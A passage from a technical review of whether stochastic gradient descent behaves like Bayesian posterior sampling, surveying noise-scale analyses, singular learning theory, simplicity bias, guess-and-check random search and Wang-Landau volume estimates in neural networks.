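Smith and Le used the analogy with Langevin dynamics to explain why test accuracy often falls when batches get larger. They defined a noise scale of about ηN/B, where η is the learning rate, N the number of training examples and B the batch size. Mandt and colleagues' matching rule sets this quantity to 2/C, where C is the gradient variance, so for a given C it acts as a temperature relative to the posterior. At a temperature of 1, Langevin dynamics ends up in each valley of the loss with probability proportional to the valley's share of the posterior, which favours broad valleys over narrow ones of the same depth. Too little noise would lose this preference, and too much would keep the weights from reaching low loss. If so,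 there is a best noise scale, and the best batch size should grow in proportion to both the learning rate and the number of examples.

To test this, Smith and Le trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 handwritten digits. Training failed with batches smaller than about 10, and test accuracy peaked at an intermediate size. The best batch size was proportional to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, and proportional to the number of examples above about 20,000. But in both of these experiments the number of passes through the data was 10,000 divided by the noise scale, so the same pattern would appear if there were a best number of passes rather than a best noise scale. The momentum experiment avoids this problem. Momentum carries part of each step over to the next, which raises the noise scale, and the best batch size rose with momentum even though the number of steps stayed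 the same. The results support the idea that the strength of the noise matters, but they don't test whether the noise has the right shape for a posterior.

### The learning coefficient

Smith and Le estimate a valley's share of the posterior by dividing by the square root of the curvature in each direction. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) stress in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that this fails if some curvatures are zero. Neural networks have many directions of zero curvature, because many weight settings compute the same function. Mandt and colleagues' quadratic bowl also excludes these directions.

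Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures volume instead of curvature. The volume of weight settings whose expected loss is within t of the minimum shrinks like t^λ as t goes to 0, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor, and λ is called the learning coefficient. If the loss is w², these settings form an interval of length 2√t, so λ is 1/2. If it is w⁴, the length is 2t^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. A quadratic bowl in d weights has λ = d/2, but the two-weight loss w₁²w₂² has λ = 1/2 instead of 1. In this sense, 2λ is the effective number of weights in use.

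Among regions that fit the data equally well, the Bayesian posterior favours those with a smaller coefficient λ. The negative logarithm of the probability that a region gives to N examples, averaged over the prior, is about N times the region's lowest loss plus λ ln N. If two regions fit equally well and have coefficients 1/2 and 1, the odds in favour of the first grow like √N. Apart from constant factors, they reach about 100 to 1 at 10,000 examples. Murfet and colleagues also report Watanabe's result that the Bayesian model average has an expected KL divergence from the truth of about λ/N. A single best-fitting weight setting generally does worse in singular models. The standard forms of these results assume that the class contains the truth. They are also theorems about the Bayesian posterior, so they apply to SGD only if SGD has the same preference.

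### A tempered posterior with limited access

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, argue that SGD does share this preference, with a distortion. They observe that, late in training, weights move away from their starting point more slowly than a random walk would. They model this as water seeping through porous rock, with low-loss weight settings as the pores. The local learning coefficient, which is λ measured in a small ball around one weight setting, describes how much room the pores offer. The spectral dimension d describes how quickly the moving weights reach new settings. In this model, the distance travelled after time t grows like t^(d/2λ).

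If SGD reaches a steady state in a region, its density there is

density ∝ e^(−loss/D), with D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d)

where loss is the average log-loss and ξ is the length scale over which the model smooths out fine detail. The likelihood of N examples is e^(−N × loss), so the steady state is the likelihood raised to the power 1/(ND). This is a tempered posterior whose temperature depends on the local geometry. Hennick and De Baerdemacker conclude that SGD concentrates more heavily than the posterior in some regions because it can't reasonably reach others.

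The formula contains no prior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker multiply it by an arbitrary prior to recover a posterior, so the result doesn't identify which prior a Bayesian learner would need to resemble SGD. The derivation also assumes large batches, a learning coefficient that is constant within the region, and a steady state. They show that the steady state disappears if the weights also drift steadily, however slowly, in an unbounded space.

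The weakest step replaces the direction-dependent noise with a single number D. The proof assumes noise proportional to curvature and shows that a small enough learning rate or large enough batches bring it arbitrarily close to equal noise in every direction. But this happens only because all of the noise shrinks to zero. The ratios between directions stay the same, and those ratios made SGD differ from the posterior in the example with curvatures 10 and 0.1.

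The experiments offer limited support. On image and language models, a power law fitted the distance travelled almost perfectly, but Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated d from the slope of that same curve, so the fit can't test the relation between d and λ. They also compared SGD directly with a posterior by training 500 small networks on 512 points arranged in two crescents. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's share of SGD solutions with its share of SGLD samples. Before correction, SGD's most common cluster was different from SGLD's. After correction with ξ = 0.5, the two distributions nearly agreed, with a KL divergence of 0.009. But they picked ξ by checking which values fitted well, and they started the SGLD chains from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and learning coefficient. The comparison therefore shows that an adjusted SGD distribution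 can match a local posterior near SGD's own solutions, but not how SGD's solutions compare with the whole posterior.

### Drifting along the perfect fits

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, August 2026) provides a clearer mechanism for the preference. Larsson studies Langevin dynamics that starts at a perfect fit, in the limit where the gradient is very strong compared with the noise. In this limit, the weights can only move along the set where the loss is exactly zero.

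The loss w₁⁴w₂² is zero on both axes. Its learning coefficient is 1/2 on the axis w₂ = 0 and 1/4 on the axis w₁ = 0. If the weights start on the first axis, away from the origin, noise keeps pushing them slightly off it and the gradient pushes them back. The valley around the axis widens towards the origin, so these small excursions produce an average drift of strength 2/w₁ in that direction, which grows without limit as the weights approach the origin. Larsson's heuristic calculation suggests that the weights reach the second axis and stay on it forever, moving along it. They would then end up in the region with the smaller coefficient even though this doesn't lower the loss. Larsson's theorem covers real-analytic losses in general and identifies the limiting motion within each region, but leaves open whether Langevin dynamics converges to it and how the motions in different regions join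 up.

Larsson's result is hard to apply to ordinary SGD because it assumes noise that continues at full strength. Batch noise vanishes at a perfect fit, as in the exact solutions, so plain SGD stops there. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) found the same fading in networks without nonlinear units: under simplifying assumptions, the noise along each component of the target peaks before the network has fully learned that component, then decays to zero. Larsson's result also excludes networks with ReLU units, whose output has kinks.

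Training time is the other difficulty, as it was for the two valleys with a ridge between them. *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (2026) studies the same problem for singular minima, where the local geometry determines each minimum's share of the stationary distribution and the barrier affects the time needed to cross. That distribution describes where one very long run spends its time, but users of neural networks typically train for a limited time and keep the final weights. How often separate runs end at each function therefore also depends on the starting weights and the early part of training. Mandt and colleagues leave early training out of their analysis because their assumptions often fail there.

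## Repeated training compared with the Bayesian posterior

We can also compare SGD with the posterior without a theory of its noise. We train the same network thousands of times from fresh random starts and count how often training reaches each function, then compare these frequencies with the posterior. Computing the posterior requires the prior over functions, which depends on how much of weight space each function occupies.

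### How much of weight space each function occupies

For a tiny network, we can work out the parameter-function map by hand. Suppose a network has two binary inputs, a and b, and outputs 1 if xa + yb + z is positive and 0 otherwise, where x, y and z are its adjustable parameters. A commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, an online explainer of this line of research, calculated how much of the parameter space three functions occupy when x, y and z are each uniform between −1 and 1. The function that always outputs 1 occupies 13/48, OR (1 if at least one input is 1) occupies 2/48, and AND (1 only if both are) occupies 1/48. By symmetry, the function that always outputs 0 also occupies 13/48, so the two constant functions fill more than half the space, though there are 16 possible functions of two binary inputs. No values of x, y and z compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly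 one input is 1.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured the map for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs, so each function is a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They drew up to 10 billion random weight settings and counted how often each function came up. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions, so the most common one turned up about once in 90 draws. If all functions were equally likely, a sample of that size would almost certainly not contain any function twice. If the formula holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders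 of magnitude, but the sample could reach only the first ten or so.

To measure complexity, they wrote out each function's 128 outputs in a fixed order and applied a Lempel-Ziv measure, which comes from file compression and gives low scores to strings with many repeated patterns. All the high-probability functions had low scores. The probabilities also obeyed a bound from algorithmic information theory:

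P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the complexity score of function f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. If a is 1, ten more bits of complexity reduce the upper bound on a function's probability by a factor of about 1,000.

The bound comes from a coding argument. Suppose a function comes up once in 1,000 random draws. If we give shorter codewords to more probable functions, this one gets a codeword of about ten bits. A program that contains a description of the network, a decoding procedure and the codeword can compute the function. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it, so here it is at most ten bits plus a fixed overhead. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed in general, so the Lempel-Ziv score serves as a proxy.

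The networks' bias is an empirical finding, because the coding argument's bound would also hold if every function were equally likely, as Mingard and colleagues point out. The argument also assumes a finite number of weight settings. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020) meets this condition by using a single-layer network with seven inputs and three-bit weights and enumerating all 2²⁴ settings. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) lists RNA shapes and models of financial markets among other systems that show the same bias.

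De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved a related result for very wide random networks, using the Gaussian-process limit. They measured simplicity by how many input bits must change before the label does. For an input of n bits, the nearest input with the opposite label is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) flips away, which is about five flips for 1,000 bits. In their simulations, flipping bits at random changes the label after about n/3 flips. For a function drawn uniformly from all possible functions, the nearest input with the opposite label is on average one flip away, and random flipping changes the label after two flips on average. One flip changes a wide network's output by an amount of order 1/√n, so it usually takes many flips to change the output's sign, which determines the label.

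This kind of simplicity is narrower than having a short program. The parity function, which tells whether the number of ones is even, has a very short program, but flipping any bit changes its output. De Palma and colleagues' result therefore implies that parity is exponentially unlikely as n grows. The explainer uses a nearly identical function, whether the number of black pixels is even, as an example of the low-complexity mappings that supposedly occupy large volumes. In the comments, Chris Mingard agreed that the evidence shows only that functions with large volumes are simple. Some simple functions, such as Mingard's example of the identity function, have small volumes.

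### Weakening the simplicity bias

If networks generalise because of their simplicity bias, a network with a weaker bias should generalise worse. This is hard to test with ReLU units, because the spread of the random weights hardly affects the bias. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, used tanh units instead. When the weights of a deep tanh network are widely spread, the network becomes chaotic, so small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and its simplicity bias weakens.

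In one experiment, ten-layer networks were trained on 64 of the 128 seven-bit inputs until they got every training label right, then tested on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks with a weight spread of 1 made far fewer errors than networks with a spread of 8. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training set did no better than chance.

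Even at a spread of 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. This did not offset the greater number of complex functions, since the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. If each function's probability falls like 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and random weights produce every level of complexity about equally often. This is roughly what happened at a spread of 1. But if the probability falls only like 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 together come up about 1,000 times as often as functions of complexity 20.

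They then predicted how complex the functions found by SGD would be. For each level of complexity, they multiplied its probability under random weights by the chance that its most accurate functions would fit the training set. A function that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs, for example, fits 64 random examples with probability 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1 per cent. The predictions captured the main trends in 1,000 training runs at both spreads, so SGD did not make up for a poor prior. On handwritten digits and small photographs, the test error also rose with the weight spread and the number of layers. Changing the spread changes where training starts as well as the prior, so the rise in error doesn't isolate the prior's effect. The successful predictions are better evidence of that effect because they used only the prior and the data.

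### Counting where training ends

Matching overall complexity is a weak test because many functions have the same complexity score. To compare individual functions, we return to the two-input network and train it on the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), both with label 1. It can fit these examples in three ways, by computing the constant function 1, OR, or NAND (the opposite of AND). These functions occupy 13/48, 2/48 and 1/48 of weight space, and rescaling these shares to sum to one gives the posterior.

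For gradient descent, let the loss be the total amount by which xa + yb + z falls below zero on the two training inputs. Start from random weights with the same uniform distribution, take tiny steps and stop at the first perfect fit. The runs then end at the three functions in the following proportions:

| Function | Output for (0, 0) | Output for (1, 1) | Posterior | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
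| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 81% | 57% |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 13% | 25% |
| NAND | 1 | 0 | 6% | 18% |

The functions rank in the same order in both columns, and no share differs by more than a factor of three. But if the true function is always 1, the expected error on the two unseen inputs is 9 per cent for a posterior draw and 21 per cent for gradient descent. A third of the gradient descent runs fit the examples from the start and never move. The others stop at the edge of the region of perfect fits, where OR and NAND are more common than in the interior.

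Mingard and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for practical networks in 2020. Their main task was to separate even from odd handwritten digits, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. They identified each function by its labels on the test images, so 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions could fit the training set. They did a million training runs of a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, each from a fresh random start. They stopped each run after the first pass through the data at which every training label was right, and discarded runs that never reached that point. For the posterior, they drew a million samples from the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network and converted each one into 100 labels.

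With squared error as the loss, the average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the posterior samples. The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the probability under each method, and each function's probability typically agreed between the methods to within a factor of ten.

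The experiment mainly shows that SGD and the posterior misclassify the same images at similar rates. Mingard and colleagues found that a few hard test images caused most of the errors, and that errors on different images were almost independent of one another. If two methods agree on how often each of ten hard images is misclassified, they will also agree on the probabilities of all 1,024 combinations of those errors, so the hundreds of matching functions are not independent confirmations.

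Comparing functions revealed differences that the average error did not show. The comparison also included the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent in infinitely wide networks. Its error was 1.69 per cent, between those of the other two methods, but it missed functions that made up about a third of the SGD runs. In this test, the Bayesian approximation described SGD better than the approximation derived from gradient descent.

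The two methods also agreed on other networks and data, but to varying degrees. For a convolutional network (a type designed for images) trained with squared error to sort pictures of clothing into two groups, SGD and the Gaussian process both returned the same function more than 99 per cent of the time. For an LSTM that classified film reviews, 77 per cent of the trained networks and 54 per cent of the posterior samples had functions that both methods found, but there were only 2,200 training runs. On a small set of radar measurements, the posterior included almost all the functions that Adam found, but more than half of its probability was on functions that Adam never found.

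### Batch size, optimiser and random labels

The posterior has no batch size or learning rate, so it predicts the same errors whatever we choose for them. With log-loss and Adam on the digit task, the average error rose from 1.13 per cent with batches of 32 to 2.67 per cent with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate reduced the error for batches of 512 to 2.14 per cent. With squared-error loss, larger batches did better.

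The choice of optimiser also affected the error. With batches of 128, four variants of SGD had errors of 2.63 per cent (Adagrad), 2.20 per cent (Adam), 1.23 per cent (Adadelta) and 1.02 per cent (RMSprop). Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order because they are small compared with the many orders of magnitude over which the posterior probabilities vary, but a 2.6-fold difference in error would matter to anyone choosing an optimiser. Training for another 64 passes through the data after reaching a perfect fit reduced Adam's error to about 1.7 per cent and brought its function probabilities closer to the posterior on average.

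Mingard and colleagues offer a heuristic explanation for the agreement. If the volumes of different functions vary enormously, other influences are comparatively weak, so the set of starting points from which SGD reaches a function should roughly grow with the function's volume. They compare this to the evolution of RNA molecules, where the shapes that random sequences produce most often tend to appear first. Unlike the analyses of batch noise, this argument doesn't require the weights to settle into a stationary distribution. It also implies that the agreement should fade when the volumes are less unequal.

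Giving 20 per cent of the training digits random labels makes the posterior much less concentrated. With these labels, the average error was 13.4 per cent for SGD and 5.8 per cent for the Gaussian process. SGD still found nearly all the functions with high posterior probability, but the functions that both methods found accounted for only 24 per cent of the SGD runs. Two finite samples from the same broad distribution can overlap little, but this wouldn't explain why SGD made more than twice as many errors. Less training data had a similar effect. With 1,000 correctly labelled digits, functions found by sampling the Gaussian process made up only about 40 per cent of what Adagrad found.

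Attri and Guth's networks also disagreed about new images after training on random labels, but this did not show whether their disagreement resembled a posterior's. In the noisy-digit experiment, the distribution of SGD solutions clearly differed from the estimated posterior. SGD therefore seems most Bayesian when the posterior is concentrated on a few functions, which is also when a Bayesian and a good optimiser would make nearly the same predictions.

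### An estimated posterior on small tasks

The comparison uses the posterior of an infinitely wide network, so differences between SGD and the estimated posterior could come from SGD or from the estimate. The log-loss comparison also relies on an approximation called expectation propagation, which underestimated many probabilities. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the results by a constant so that they summed to one. This constant was 3.59 for the digits but about 115,000 for the LSTM. The LSTM's log-loss results can therefore support the claim that SGD's probabilities correlate with the estimated ones, but not that the two are similar in size.

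They checked the infinite-width estimate on the seven-bit network, which is small enough for direct sampling. They drew 10 billion random weight settings and kept those that gave the right output on 32 training inputs. Functions appeared among the remaining samples at frequencies of the same order of magnitude as under SGD. With log-loss, SGD made the most probable functions about twice as likely as the posterior did. This is the most direct evidence in the paper, because it compares SGD with the finite network's own posterior. But too few samples would have remained unless random networks computed the target functions fairly often, so the check covers only targets that are fairly probable under the prior. The guess-and-check experiments in the next section extend this approach.

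The tasks were also small because larger test sets need far more training runs. If errors on different images are independent, a function with probability 1/100 on a test set of 100 images has a probability of around 1/10,000 on a set of 200, so doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs needed. All the tasks had only two labels, and the posterior gave zero probability to any function that made even one training error. If identical inputs can have different correct outputs, as with the next word of a text, no function can avoid training errors, and the comparison would need a different likelihood.

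### Are networks "kind of Bayesian"?

Joar Skalse, a co-author of the 2020 paper, summarised the research on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety discussion site, in *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian* (2020). According to the post, understanding inductive bias is key to predicting how networks behave in new situations. It might also help with problems such as the risk of mesa-optimisation, in which a trained network itself searches for ways to achieve some goal.

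One commenter took the results as strong evidence that researchers should look for the source of inductive bias in the architecture rather than in SGD. The same commenter found the results hard to reconcile with earlier experiments in which SGD and random search behaved differently, and later called random search a good first-order approximation to SGD, with second-order effects of unclear importance. Another inferred that networks probably only interpolate between training examples, as Gaussian processes do. Others thought the word "Bayesian" obscured the plainer claim that SGD finds functions roughly in proportion to their volume. Skalse accepted that the wording could mislead, and added that the match depends on the starting distribution. For example, if every weight starts at zero, SGD does not behave like sampling from that distribution.

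The sharpest dispute about simplicity was over the baseline. A commenter argued that any model which treats its inputs as vectors will tend to give similar inputs similar labels. Such a model will look simple compared with a function drawn uniformly from all possible functions, so the measured bias may be weak evidence of anything special about neural networks. Skalse replied that several complexity measures gave similar results, and that the researchers had to use a finite set of functions to estimate probabilities by sampling. This reply supports the existence of a bias, but doesn't address the objection that other learning methods may have one too.

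Features stay fixed in the Gaussian-process limit. A sceptic commenting on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* argued that networks trained by SGD can develop units that detect specific things, such as cars, and may generalise differently as a result. Mingard answered that the Gaussian process served only to measure volumes. Random sampling gives the same posterior whether we draw all the layers at once or draw the early layers first and then the last one, as long as we redraw every layer after each failed attempt to fit the data. Feature learning might therefore help networks of small width fit the data without changing which fits they favour.

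The sceptic pointed out that this equivalence concerns random sampling, and that SGD might produce features with a different distribution. Mingard called the claim a conjecture and wanted a rigorous comparison between SGD and the posterior of a finite network before accepting it. In the 2025 paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues wrote that SGD probably enables feature learning, and that this probably helps explain why networks outperform other methods on large datasets. They also attributed much of the progress of models such as GPT-4 to biases that the optimiser introduces.

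The digit experiment treats two networks as the same function if they agree on 100 test images from the same collection as the training images. Networks that agree on those images may still give different answers to photographs of house numbers or to deliberately altered digits. Even perfect agreement between SGD and the posterior on the test images therefore wouldn't establish that they agree in the new situations that interest the forum, and more training runs wouldn't remove this limit.

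## Random search compared with gradient descent

The simplest way to draw from a network's own posterior is to guess. In guess-and-check, we draw random weights, test whether the network labels every training example correctly, and start again if it doesn't. Suppose that random weights fit the training set with probability p, and compute one particular fitting function h with probability P(h). The search can end at h on the first draw, or on the second after one failure, and so on, so its total chance of ending there is

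P(h) + (1 − p)P(h) + (1 − p)²P(h) + … = P(h)/p

The probability that guess-and-check returns a function h is the posterior probability of h, if the posterior rules out every function that makes a training error. Each run is therefore one exact draw from the finite network's posterior, without the Gaussian process approximation that Mingard and colleagues mostly used. In the two-input network from the previous section, random weights fit both training examples one time in three, so the search takes three draws on average. It ends at the constant function 81 per cent of the time.

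Random search soon takes too much computation as tasks grow. A learner that labelled images by flipping coins would fit 32 two-class examples about once in 4.3 billion draws, and each extra example would double the number of draws needed.

### The volume hypothesis

In 2022, Chiang and colleagues used guess-and-check to argue for the volume hypothesis, the claim that trained networks generalise because settings that generalise well fill most of the space of weight settings that fit the data. If so, almost any method that fits the data will generalise well, and SGD's biases matter little. On small image tasks, they found that networks found by guess-and-check and by SGD had similar test accuracy when they had the same loss, normalised for the size of the weights.

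Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this parity to the starting weights, which Chiang and colleagues had drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. In the ReLU networks they studied, multiplying one layer's weights by 20 multiplies the outputs by 20 and leaves every label unchanged, so the scale doesn't affect guess-and-check. It does affect SGD, because the slope of the log-loss with respect to the correct label's lead over the other label shrinks as that lead grows. The slope is 0.27 when the output for the correct label leads by 1, and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ when it leads by 20. With large starting weights, SGD therefore almost stops as soon as it fits the training set.

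Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 small image networks that fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent on test images and guess-and-check 82.8 per cent. With the standard scaling of the starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, while guess-and-check hardly changed. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. Although these already fitted the training set, further training improved almost all of them and made them much like ordinary SGD networks. This happens because log-loss keeps falling as the correct label's lead grows, even after every label is right.

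The normalisation was a separate problem. Chiang and colleagues divided each network's output by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights). This can treat wide and narrow networks differently even when they do the same thing. For example, a 4 × 4 identity matrix has norm 2 and a 100 × 100 one has norm 10, although both pass their input through unchanged. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope of the output that they found on the training and test images. When networks were compared at the same normalised loss, guess-and-check improved with width under the old normalisation but got worse under the new one. Peleg and Hein therefore based their conclusions on plain average test accuracy.

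By that measure, widening the network helped SGD and did little for guess-and-check. The probability that random weights fit the data stayed the same. Adding layers made random weights less likely to fit the data and lowered the accuracy of guess-and-check, while SGD's accuracy either fell or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. Their tasks had two classes and at most 32 training examples. They suspect that depth would help guess-and-check if it had more data, but testing this would have taken too much computation.

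SGD did not find the best predictor in the class either. When Peleg and Hein trained their narrowest network on 400 examples, it reached weights that generalised much better than those it found from the small training sets, even though the better weights had been in the class all along. With 32 examples, SGD beat a typical posterior draw but still generalised much worse than the best predictor in the class.

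### A solvable case

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that width and depth can have opposite effects on guess-and-check in matrix factorisation, where a learner reconstructs a table of numbers from a few measurements. The network is a product of d matrices with inner dimension k, so its depth is d and its width is k.

The true table has low rank, meaning that its rows are combinations of a few patterns. For example, suppose that every entry of a 2 × 2 table is 1, and the learner is given three of them. A learner biased toward tables of rank one, whose rows are multiples of one another, will fill in the fourth entry correctly. A very wide random network has no such bias. As the width grows, the entries of its table become independent Gaussians, so knowing three of them gives no information about the fourth. Guess-and-check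 gets the three given entries right and draws the fourth from the prior, as the linear model with two weights did for the input (1, −1).

Alexander and colleagues proved that, for antisymmetric activation functions such as tanh or no activation at all, the probability that a fitting network generalises well approaches the probability for a network drawn without looking at the data as the width k grows. With Gaussian weights, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. A posterior draw from a very wide two-layer linear network therefore does no better than chance. An earlier theorem by other researchers shows that gradient descent from very small starting weights recovers the table in the two-layer linear case, if the measurements are informative enough.

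Depth has the opposite effect because a product of many random Gaussian matrices is close to rank one. For linear networks whose Gaussian weights are rescaled to keep the product at a fixed size, and a true table of rank one, the probability that guess-and-check generalises badly falls at least as fast as 1/d as the depth d grows. This result depends heavily on the assumption about the true table, because depth concentrates the prior near rank one and the theorem covers only rank-one targets.

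In experiments with 5 × 5 tables and 15 measurements, guess-and-check did worse as the networks got wider and better as they got deeper, as the theorems predict. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that the width theorem leaves open whether requiring a closer fit to the measurements at each width would make guess-and-check work in wide networks, because the theorem keeps the required fit the same as the width grows.

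Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that a ReLU network drawn uniformly at random from those that fit the data generalises if a much smaller network explains the data, though their error bound grows in proportion to the large network's width.

### Measuring volume with a random walk

Guess-and-check discards nearly all its draws. The Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists introduced in 2001, is better for measuring rare regions. It estimates how many states a physical system has at each energy. For a network, we group the weight settings by training and test accuracy and use the algorithm to estimate the size g of each group.

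Suppose one group contains 1,000 settings and another contains 1. A random walk that accepts every move would spend a thousandth as much time in the small group as in the large one. The Wang-Landau walk accepts a move with probability

min(1, g of the current group / g of the proposed group)

so it always accepts a move into the small group, and accepts only one in 1,000 of the moves back. It then spends equal time in both. Since the sizes are unknown, the algorithm starts by setting them all to 1 and multiplies a group's estimate by a factor f, initially 2.718, at every visit. This discourages the walk from returning to groups that it has visited often. When the visits are spread almost evenly, the algorithm replaces f by its square root and starts counting again. By the time f is very close to 1, the estimates have settled to the right proportions. The group with perfect training accuracy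 and the largest g then gives the test accuracy of a typical fitting network.

Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied the method to 40 points on two arms of a spiral, comparing networks at the same training loss instead of requiring a perfect fit. A network with three hidden layers of six units averaged 71 per cent accuracy on test points after 2,000 passes of training with Adam, against 83 per cent for a typical random network with that loss. The random networks were more accurate in all eight comparisons, by 9 to 12 percentage points.

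Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this to house prices, handwritten digits and the properties of polymers, using a faster version of the algorithm that follows the gradient of the loss. The typical random network did better than SGD on most tasks, which they call a high-entropy advantage, where entropy is the logarithm of volume. On the polymers, where they sampled only the last part of a pretrained language model, it did about as well as SGD or slightly better. On another spiral task, the advantage shrank as they widened the network from 30 units per layer, and disappeared at 1,000.

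These findings support the volume hypothesis, since good solutions filled most of the space at low training loss. But they are evidence against SGD as a posterior sampler, because a posterior sampler should have matched the typical random network, and SGD did worse. According to a related study, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, gradient-based optimisers can trap the network in a poor state before it reaches a typical one, much like cooling a liquid too fast.

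### More data, smaller gaps

Peleg and Hein had found that SGD did better than random search, and Yang and colleagues had found that it did worse. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the amount of training data explained the difference. They ran the Wang-Landau algorithm on image networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, with 30, 300 or 600 training images in ten classes. Their base network has 75,958 weights and so about 10²²⁸⁶⁶ possible settings. The longest run took 645 hours.

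The gradient-trained networks used BinaryConnect, a method for training binary weights, together with the Adam optimizer. Test accuracy was measured on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The wider network has about twice as many weights as the base network.

| Network | Training images | Random sampling | SGD | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 |
| Base | 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 |
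| Base | 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 |
| Wider | 30 | 30.9% | 58.0% | 27.1 |
| Wider | 300 | 68.7% | 83.6% | 14.9 |
| Wider | 600 | 77.1% | 87.3% | 10.2 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD's advantage generally shrinks with more data. They also found that the networks that fit the training data became more alike in test accuracy, so drawing one at random was less risky. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, SGD's advantage with 600 images was 8.4 points for the base network and 11.7 for the wider one.

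How fast the gap between random sampling and gradient descent closes depends on how we measure it. Part of the narrowing on MNIST comes from SGD's small batches. Gradient descent on the full training set did better than SGD, reaching 58.7 per cent accuracy with 30 images and 88.5 per cent with 600 for the base network. Random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, even though the gap in percentage points more than halved.

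The amount of data alone also can't explain why the earlier studies disagree. Random networks did better than SGD in Yang and colleagues' digit experiment, which had 250 training images, but SGD won by 11.7 points in Pakman and colleagues' experiment, which had 300. The size of the networks and the type of weights could matter more. Yang and colleagues used 362 real-valued weights, barely more than the number of images, while Pakman and colleagues used about 76,000 binary weights. Yang and colleagues' own results on width suggest that a large surplus of weights removes the advantage of random networks. Binary weights also complicate the comparison because gradient descent can't take small steps between +1 and −1, and we don't know how the gap would change for ordinary networks of the same size.

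The studies also disagree about which architectures make random sampling work better:

| Study | Task | Effect of width | Effect of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | Two classes of images, up to 32 examples | Little change | Worse |
| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorisation | Worse | Better |
| Zhang | Spiral, 40 points | Worse | Better |
| Pakman and colleagues | Ten classes of images, 30 to 600 examples | Usually better | Mixed |

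Some of this probably comes from the experiments using different priors. They drew random weights from a uniform distribution, a rescaled Gaussian or coin flips, and each gives a different prior over functions. The volume of good solutions therefore depends on how the weights are drawn as well as on the architecture.

### Same answers, different weights

Two networks can also give identical answers and still differ in ways that matter later. In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 67, using AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. They took a second network from a Wang-Landau simulation, from the largest region at its training loss. Both networks had the same overall weight size and gave the right answer for every test pair, so they would have counted as equal in a comparison of functions.

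They then trained both networks with AdamW on the original examples plus 500 new ones with random inputs and labels, until the networks had memorised the new examples. Accuracy on the original test pairs fell to about 75 per cent for the network trained with AdamW from the start, and to about 95 per cent for the sampled one. Both networks lost less accuracy when the new examples followed a rule closer to the original task. With addition modulo 37, accuracy was about 97 per cent for the AdamW network and about 100 per cent for the sampled one.

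The ten repetitions varied the later training but all started from a single network of each kind, so the experiment doesn't measure how much AdamW networks differ from one another. It does show a limit of the comparisons in the previous section. Even if SGD reached every function exactly as often as the posterior does, it could still leave the weights in unusual places, which would matter to anyone who trained the network further.

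### The volume around one trained network

Guess-and-check is only practical for up to a few dozen examples, and the largest network that Yang and colleagues sampled had about a million weights. For bigger networks, we can instead start from one trained network and measure the region around it. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) defines the network's local volume as the probability that randomly drawn starting weights land in that region. The region contains the weight settings that we can reach in a straight line from the trained network without its predictions changing by more than a set amount, usually 0.01 nats of KL divergence.

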